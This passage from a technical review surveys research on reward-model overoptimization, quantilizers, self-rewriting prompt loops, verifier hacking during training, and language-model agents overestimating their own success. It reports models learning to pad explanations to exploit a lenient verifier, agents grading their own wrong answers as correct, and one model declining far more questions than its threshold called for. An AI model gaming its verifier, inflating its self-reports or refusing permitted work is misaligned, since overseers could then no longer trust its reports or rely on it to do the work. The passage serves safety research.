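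| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced the fall on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, although the network had trained only on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, picking the most typical response worked better than using the reward model at all. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

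The penalty measures how unusual a response is, not how wrong it is. In these tests, typical responses were more often correct and in the required format. If a model's typical plans were dangerous, the penalty would favor them.

A *quantilizer* limits selection more simply. It ranks the responses by score and picks one at random from the top share $q$, for example the top 10%. This makes each response at most $1/q$ times as likely as it would be without selection, so the expected harm also increases by at most a factor of $1/q$. If unselected responses cause an average harm of 0.001, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ causes an expected harm of at most 0.01, even if every harmful response gets a top score.

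Best-of-N has the same kind of guarantee with $N$ in place of $1/q$, so its guarantee weakens as the agent generates more responses. The quantilizer avoids this but tends to choose lower-quality responses. If the scores are accurate and quality is normally distributed, a random choice from the top 10% is on average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.24 for the best of 1,000. The guarantee is also of little use if the model's responses are already dangerous before selection, or if the agent makes so many choices that small risks add up.

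### Loops that rewrite their own instructions

Some agents choose among possible changes to themselves. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied a loop in which a language model reads its current instruction and some of its mistakes, then writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop tests each version on a small set of questions, adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction, and repeats with the same questions. Hu and Tang measured the real effect on 600 other questions.

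They model the measured gain of version $k$ as

$$\hat{\Delta}_k = \Delta_k + c + \eta_k$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the true gain, which varies between versions with standard deviation $s$. All four versions share the error $c$ because the agent uses the same instruction and questions to compare them. The last term is the version's own error, with standard deviation $e$.

The shared error can't change which version wins. The winner's measured gain is on average $1.03\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$ above the average of the four, but only a share $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ of that lead is real. The rest is luck, so if the questions are new, the measured gain is too high by

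$$1.03\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

For example, suppose the true gains have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and each version's own error is 7.1 points with 16 questions. The winner is then overrated by 6.7 points and is really only 1.2 points better than the average version. With 256 questions, the error drops to 1.8 points, so the winner is overrated by 0.9 points and is really 2.7 points better than average.

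A rewrite that beats the average version often fails to improve on the current one. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction usually helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction. Accepting only apparent improvements adds further bias. A version that is truly worse by one standard deviation of its measurement error looks better 16% of the time, and when it does, its measured gain is on average 1.53 standard deviations too high.

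Hu and Tang then ran a larger study with hypotheses fixed in advance and eight runs per condition. It covered three tasks: sorting questions by the type of answer they ask for (TREC), sorting bank customers' requests (Banking77), and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K). The loop's final score was 13 to 20 points above its real accuracy with 16 test questions, and 1 to 5 points above it with 256. In the Banking77 runs with 16 questions, the score rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

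Using more questions also sometimes led to better choices. On TREC, using 256 questions instead of 16 increased the real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for a small model and from 14.0 to 20.4 points for a larger one. On GSM8K, using more questions made no clear difference.

The table shows the gains when a newer model started from an instruction that was already good. Gains are in percentage points, averaged over four runs.

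| Task | Test questions | Gain the loop reported | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| TREC | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

GEPA, a widely used tool for improving instructions, also overestimated its gains. With 16 questions, its own scores showed an improvement of 18.8 points on Banking77, but the real improvement was 1.2 points.

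### Why better acceptance rules did not help

Shrinking an estimate or checking it a second time can improve a single decision, so Hu and Tang tried both in the loop. For their Bayesian threshold, they combined each measured gain with a prior from earlier runs and accepted a version only if the result was positive. For their confirmation test, they picked a version using half the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half.

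Neither the Bayesian threshold nor the confirmation test beat accepting the version with the highest score. With 16 questions, runs with the Bayesian threshold ended 2.1 points lower on average, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points lower to 0.1 higher. Runs with the confirmation test ended 1.6 points lower, which could be due to chance. A standard significance test did much worse on TREC, where runs ended 7.4 points lower with the smaller model and 12.3 points lower with the larger one.

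One possible reason is that once the simple loop has adopted a version with a lucky score, later versions have to beat that score on the same questions, which blocks many harmful changes. The results fit this explanation, since with 16 questions, later changes were overrated by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 predicted by the model for new questions. But Hu and Tang did not test the mechanism directly.

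In Li's simulations, keeping a lucky score could improve the agent's choices. When the noise in the scores was as large as the spread in quality, an agent that stored the current version's score reached a true quality of 3.52 after 8,192 evaluations, though it overrated that version by 3.62. An agent that rescored both versions for every comparison stopped improving at 1.14. In an exploratory run with a real language model, however, storing scores gave no advantage within 400 evaluations. An inflated score is therefore a poor measure of progress, but it doesn't always lead to worse choices.

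Hu and Tang recommend measuring progress by testing the first and latest instructions on 64 questions that the loop has never used. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. An error of 5.7 points is still about as large as a typical gain, so telling whether a small improvement is real would take a few hundred questions. Their experiments cover instructions for question-answering tasks and models with up to 27 billion parameters, but not agents that carry out actions.

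### Training against an optimistic verifier

An agent can exploit scoring errors more effectively if it also trains on the scores. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies this in language models trained to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. The training reward comes from a *verifier*, a program or model that checks the responses. Each request has only ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role, so a computer can work out exactly which ones determined the decision.

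The exact score rewards an explanation for citing the features that mattered and penalizes it for citing others. One faulty verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Adding irrelevant features never lowers this verifier's score, so the model learned to list nearly every feature. If three features matter and the model cites those three plus five others, the faulty verifier gives a full score, but the exact score is only about 0.55.

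After 150 training steps, the faulty verifier gave the explanations an average score of 0.940, but their exact score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised it to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

Arunkumar and colleagues also checked each verifier before training, using sample explanations whose exact scores they knew. They measured the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations (its *selection error*) and whether its scores were too high or too low on average. The faulty verifier had a selection error of 0.208, and its scores were too high on average. A verifier that looked only at the final decision had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance.

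In the original experiments, the damage from training was roughly

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of training steps in which the scores differed enough to teach the model anything. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With $s = 0.2$ and $u = 0.6$, an optimistic verifier would therefore cost 0.22 and a pessimistic one 0.09. A likely reason is that an optimistic verifier gives the model something easy to exploit, while a pessimistic one mostly wastes good examples.

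The damage from the faulty verifier replicated in direction but not in size. In ten runs with different software and models, it was always positive, and clearly above zero in seven, but it ranged from only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiments. Changing the number of trainable parameters, the numerical precision or the amount of training did not explain the gap. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage for the same selection error, though the ratio was too uncertain to confirm its size.

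Random errors are much less harmful. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write code and sometimes reversed every test result for a group of attempts. When they did this 20% of the time, the final score was within one point of training with correct results, although a loss of nearly three points is also consistent with the data. The reversed 20% cancels another 20% of the correct signal, so on average 60% remains. They drew new random errors each time, so these experiments don't cover a verifier that makes the same mistake every time.

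These experiments measure wrong answers, failed tasks and inaccurate explanations, not harmful acts. They show that selection and training can exploit scoring errors, but not how often that would lead an agent to take an irreversible action.

### Turner's argument against optimizing evaluations

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues against building agents that try to maximize evaluations of their plans. Suppose designers want an agent to make diamonds, so they build a grader that predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. An agent that maximizes the grade is pursuing high predictions rather than diamonds. If it can find a plan for which the grader wrongly predicts an absurdly large number, it will choose that plan over any that would really make diamonds. A more capable agent can search more plans, so the grader would have to avoid such errors on every plan the agent could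 find.

Turner's alternative is an agent that cares about diamonds directly and uses those values to guide its search. Such an agent would have no reason to look for plans that fool it about diamonds, and it would have a reason to avoid them, because they would leave it with fewer diamonds.

A realistic agent may compare only two or three plans, which may be too few to include one with an extreme scoring error. The best-of-N results partly support this, since the worst losses appear at large $N$. But the agent's safety then depends on how it generates those plans. A model trained on a grader's scores may already favor plans that exploit the grader, as happened with the padded explanations.

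Critics also point out that training could give an agent values that are subtly wrong, and a powerful search guided by those values would be dangerous too. Turner therefore has to show that faulty values are a smaller risk than a faulty grader. Another objection is that some agents need evaluations, because an agent that can't copy people or learn by practicing against itself may have to search a learned model and score the results with learned values.

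The experiments support Turner's claim that strong selection finds a grader's mistakes, even when the model that writes the responses isn't trying to fool anyone. They don't test the alternative, because every agent in them chooses or learns by score.

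## Language-model agents' forecasts of their own success

Language-model agents often have to decide whether to attempt a task. As with the agent that could decline to cross the cliff grid, overrating every task equally is enough to make an agent attempt too many.

### When an attempt is worth making

Suppose success brings a gain $G$, failure brings a loss $L$, and declining changes nothing. An agent that succeeds with probability $p$ should accept the task when

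$$pG > (1-p)L, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

If success gains 100 and failure loses 100, attempting a task has a positive expected value only when the chance of success is above 50%. An agent that predicts a 70% chance of success expects to gain 40 on average, but if its true chance is 40%, it loses 20 on average.

The worse a failure is, the smaller the overestimate that can lead to a bad choice. If success gains 1 and failure loses 99, an attempt is worthwhile on average only when the chance of success is above 99%. An agent that succeeds 97% of the time but predicts 99.5% is off by only 2.5 percentage points, yet it expects to gain 0.5 per attempt and actually loses 2 on average.

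*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) builds a confidence threshold $\tau$ into a scoring rule for answering questions. A right answer earns $1-\tau$, a wrong one loses $\tau$, and "I don't know" earns nothing. An agent with probability $p$ of being right therefore scores $p-\tau$ on average when it answers. With $\tau = 0.85$, an agent that is right 80% of the time but believes it is right 90% of the time expects to gain 0.05 per answer but loses 0.05 on average.

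### Nine contracts at even stakes

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although each new Claude model did improve on the last.

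In the main experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered a model nine contracts in a row. Each paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. The model stated its chance of success, accepted or declined, and then saw the result of every contract it accepted. The contracts came from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. The researchers ran 512 trials, one for each possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half of the contracts were solvable. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, the same as declining every contract. A model that predicted its success perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

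Models differed in how much they learned from failure. GPT 4.1 barely lowered its forecasts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting contracts about half the time by the fifth one and earned more as a result. The other Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also greatly increased their profits, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Even the models that learned kept predicting success more than half the time.

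Most of the extra profit came from accepting fewer contracts, since the models became only slightly better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. They could already do this to some extent, and they declined the contracts they rated lowest, most of which would have failed. The instructions also helped by describing failure on an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence.

### Optimism without a taste for risk

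Because each model gave both a forecast and a decision, Barkan and colleagues could estimate its attitude to risk separately from its optimism. For each level of past profit $w$, they looked for the forecast $p_T$ that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. A model that maximizes expected utility $u$ is indifferent at that point, so

$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

A risk-neutral model would have a threshold of 50%. A model with a threshold of 70% weighs a lost dollar about 2.3 times ($0.7/0.3$) as heavily as a gained one. The models' decisions closely followed such thresholds. Every model was somewhat risk-averse, though less so once it had lost more than $2.

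A cautious model that overestimates its chance of success can act as if it were risk-seeking. Suppose it is offered nine contracts and accepts only those it gives more than a 70% chance of success. If it gives every contract an 80% chance, it accepts all nine and fails on about half of them. A risk-seeking model would accept contracts even when it put the chance of success below 50%.

The evidence for optimism is stronger than the evidence for risk aversion. Models were instructed to decline any contract they weren't confident about, which alone could raise their threshold for accepting. A model that had learned to distrust its own forecasts would also require a higher forecast before accepting. Such distrust could explain why Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts after only a small drop in its forecasts.

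The models also gave the forecast and the decision in the same reply, so they may have picked a number to match the choice. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives some reason to suspect this. It finds that a model's stated confidence predicts whether the model will stand by an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

Every contract had the same stakes, so the experiment doesn't show whether models become more careful when the penalty for failure is larger. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer. On difficult science and reasoning questions, models kept answering even when the penalty far outweighed the reward, and their average payoff fell well below zero. If the penalty is nine times the reward, a model should answer only when it is at least 90% confident. A model that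 answers at 60% confidence will lose heavily on average, even if that confidence is accurate.

Models can also be too cautious. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the instructions set the threshold at only 10%. It also reports that models chose better when they decided whether to answer separately from answering, or when they worked through the answer, the confidence and the expected value as separate steps. A designer could instead let ordinary code compare the forecast with the threshold. The agent would then respond correctly to the stakes, but it would still act when an inflated forecast exceeded the threshold.

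### Forecasts before, during and after a task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied longer programming tasks that required changes to about four files on average. Three models each attempted 100 tasks. A separate session of the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after seeing the finished code. In a third version, the separate session had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

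| Model | Actual success | Forecast before starting | Forecast after finishing | Forecast after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Suppose an agent gains $1 when it completes a task successfully and loses $1 when it fails. With Gemini's average forecast after finishing, it would expect to earn 54 cents per task but would actually lose an average of 56 cents. Looking for bugs lowered the forecasts by 12 to 15 percentage points, but only Claude's average fell below 50%, the break-even point for this bet.

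Seeing the finished code didn't clearly improve the models' forecasts. For all three models, forecasts made before starting were slightly better at separating successes from failures, although the differences could easily be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code reassures the reviewer. In one case, a model gave itself a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not find the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing code that looked reasonable, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed.

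Doubts that arose during the work also did little to identify the attempts that would fail. Claude's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its real success rate. The drop was 46 percentage points on attempts that succeeded and 38 on attempts that failed, so an agent that stopped whenever its confidence dropped would abandon attempts that would have succeeded. In a similar experiment by Barkan and colleagues, with up to 70 tool calls per task, all the Claude Sonnet models instead became more overconfident as they worked.

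### Looking for bugs or rescaling the forecast

An ordinary reviewer tends to list reasons why the code should work, while a reviewer that has to find bugs checks where it might fail. In one task, the code was supposed to make a library website return a new identifier, but it failed. The ordinary reviewer had seen a sensible one-line addition and given it an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer had followed the data further, found that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and given it a 25% chance.

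The bug hunt can improve decisions only if it lowers the forecast more on bad code than on good code. Gemini's forecast fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8, but with so few tasks, neither difference is statistically clear. GPT's fell by 12 points on failures and 11 on successes, so the bug hunt made the model less confident about both and no better at spotting failures.

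If a forecast is simply too high, a designer can correct it with less effort by using past results. *Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve that converts stated probabilities into observed success rates. Kaddour and colleagues applied it to GPT's ordinary reviews and measured the calibration error, the average gap between forecasts and actual success rates among tasks with similar forecasts. Rescaling reduced the error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt. The 0.01 figure probably understates the error, because chance alone would typically move the success rate in a new set of 100 tasks by about 5 percentage points.

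Rescaling also can't add information that the forecasts lack. GPT's ordinary reviews gave a randomly chosen success a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure only 58% of the time (guessing would give 50%). An accurate rescaling would therefore leave most forecasts close to 35%. At even stakes, the agent would decline nearly every task and avoid an average loss of 30 cents per task, but it would also miss most of the tasks it could have solved. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that agents' stated confidence had some value for ranking but needed rescaling to be usable as a probability.

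Another option is to take the lower of the forecasts made before and after the work, much as TD3 takes the lower of two critics' estimates. This reduced GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32, but the forecasts were still 29 points too high on average. Both forecasts came from the same model and had much of the same optimistic bias. Asking different models didn't solve this problem. If a forecast above 50% counts as predicting success, all three models made the same prediction before the work began on 87% of tasks, and they were right on only 13% of those.

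### Later models, and why guessing is hard to interpret

Agents tested later in 2026 were still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before acting. On the easier of two sets, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder set, the models' forecasts fell less than their success rates, so the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

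*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that having agents reason more barely changed their overconfidence, while giving them more information about the task reduced it. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks reported 77% confidence on average but succeeded 31% of the time. Their confidence predicted failure poorly until near the end of the task, when an agent may already have taken a harmful action.

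A small agent's confidence may reflect how hard a task is without showing whether a particular attempt is going wrong. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested untrained agents on simulated household chores. The agents' confidence in the first few steps identified which of two attempts had the better outcome about 83% of the time when the attempts were at different tasks, but between 46% and 61% of the time when they were at the same task.

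Some of the evidence on the newest models comes from a test of factual knowledge run by the firm Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) explains that the instructions tell a model to answer only if it is confident, because a wrong answer is worse than none. A right answer adds a point to the net score and a wrong answer subtracts one, the same stakes as in the contracts. The firm also looks at the questions a model doesn't answer correctly and reports the share it gets wrong, as opposed to abstaining or getting them partly right. This share was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November.

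These rates don't directly measure overconfidence. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly and forecasts this accurately. If a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, the model should answer all of them. It would get about 400 wrong and abstain on none, so its rate would be 100% despite its perfect forecasts and correct choices. A model can also get a low rate by declining to answer almost every question. The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* is 1%, for a model with only about a billion parameters.

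Models may also guess because earlier scoring rewarded it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that tests which count only right answers encourage models to guess, since a guess might earn a point and "I don't know" never does. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed ten influential tests and found that only one gave credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

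Artificial Analysis' overall index gives models mixed incentives to guess. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on the knowledge test a weight of 10% and avoiding wrong answers a weight of 5%. Despite its smaller weight, the second measure can discourage guessing because it covers only questions the model didn't get right, which makes each mistake count more. For a model that gets 60% right and abstains on the rest, one more guess raises the index only if it has more than about a 56% chance of being right. The index also includes a test of hard academic questions that, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, is scored only on whether the answer matches, so any guess there can raise the score.

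A model might therefore guess because it overestimates its knowledge or because training made guessing a habit. Asking the model for a probability with each answer, as in the contract experiment, would help distinguish these causes.

### Lessons that carry luck forward

The Sonnet models improved because they received accurate feedback on whether they had succeeded. Many agents now write lessons from past runs and read them before the next one, but a run's outcome may be due to luck.

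*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with 256 invented tasks and 11 models. Each task offered two tools, one that had worked in 80% to 93% of past runs and one that had worked in 50% to 70%. Nakayashiki assigned the outcome of a run with one of the tools, and a model read about that run and wrote a lesson. A fresh session of the same model then saw the full record, the last result and the lesson, and chose a tool.

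After the better tool failed by chance, models given the lesson chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. Models that saw the same record and the same failure, but with an irrelevant note in place of the lesson, chose it 0.4% of the time. After the worse tool succeeded by luck, the lesson made almost no difference, with models choosing that tool 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% without it.

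In this test, luck made agents too pessimistic about a good option, as in the hot stove effect, rather than too optimistic about a bad one. Their choice was still riskier, because the alternative was a less reliable tool. Some of these choices are defensible, since a recent failure can mean that a tool has broken. When the record included a statement that failures were independent, the lesson's effect was only about 4 points, compared with 18 without the statement.

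The effect also varied widely between models. When given the lesson from a chance failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. The instruction for writing lessons after a failure may partly explain the effect, because it requires an explanation of the failure and a way to prevent a repeat, even if nothing was wrong with the decision. Adding a note to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time lowered the overall rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using one neutral instruction for successes and failures, with the option of recommending no change, lowered it to 3.1%. Nakayashiki didn't test whether these changes would also stop an agent from learning that a tool really had broken.

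### Rewards that agents assign to themselves

Often nobody tells the agent whether it succeeded, so it grades its own work and stores the grade. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its own wrong factual answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41% and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%. The agent later follows these answers as examples, makes new mistakes and marks some of those as correct too.

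They describe the loop with a short formula. Let $x$ be the share of trusted memories that are wrong. The agent's error rate on new tasks is $e = e_0 + \kappa x$, where $e_0$ is its error rate with a clean memory and $\kappa$ measures how much bad memories mislead it. If it accepts a share $\ell$ of its wrong answers and $s$ of its right ones, the share of wrong answers among newly trusted memories is

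$$\frac{e\,\ell}{e\,\ell + (1-e)\,s}$$

For an agent that answers questions by writing database queries, the measured values were $e_0 = 0.32$, $\kappa = 0.38$, $\ell = 0.76$ and $s = 0.90$. With these values, if the agent started with a clean memory, 28% of the first memories it trusted would be wrong. Those wrong memories would raise its error rate from 32% to 43%, so 39% of the next batch would be wrong, and the share would level off at 45%. The observed share was 42%.

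Rescaling, which worked for GPT's forecasts, doesn't help to sort these memories. If a right answer and a wrong one have the same grade, any formula that uses only the grade treats them alike. Asking another model to regrade them helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a memory's grade is too high by $b$, and the checker's own error is $\beta b + \eta$, where $\beta$ is the share of the inflation it repeats and $\eta$ is unrelated error. Moving the grade a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the checker's grade leaves an error of

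$$\left(1-\alpha(1-\beta)\right)b + \alpha\eta$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, a checker that repeats none of the inflation removes 50% of it, while one that repeats 80% of it removes 10%.

Regrading by GPT-5.4 raised the correlation between grades and correctness only from 0.22 to 0.32. When three GPT-5.4 models of different sizes all agreed on a memory's grade, they were right just 21% of the time. A checker that looked up outside evidence raised the correlation to 0.81.

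For the database agent, Asadolahi and colleagues used simple checks that needed no answer key. They stopped trusting a memory if its query crashed, returned nothing when there should have been an answer, or searched for a name that wasn't in the question. About 90% of the memories the checks flagged were wrong. On 1,534 questions, the agent scored 52.4% without memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory and 56.9% with the checks. The gain from the checks over self-graded memory was 1.9 points in one run and 3.9 in the other.
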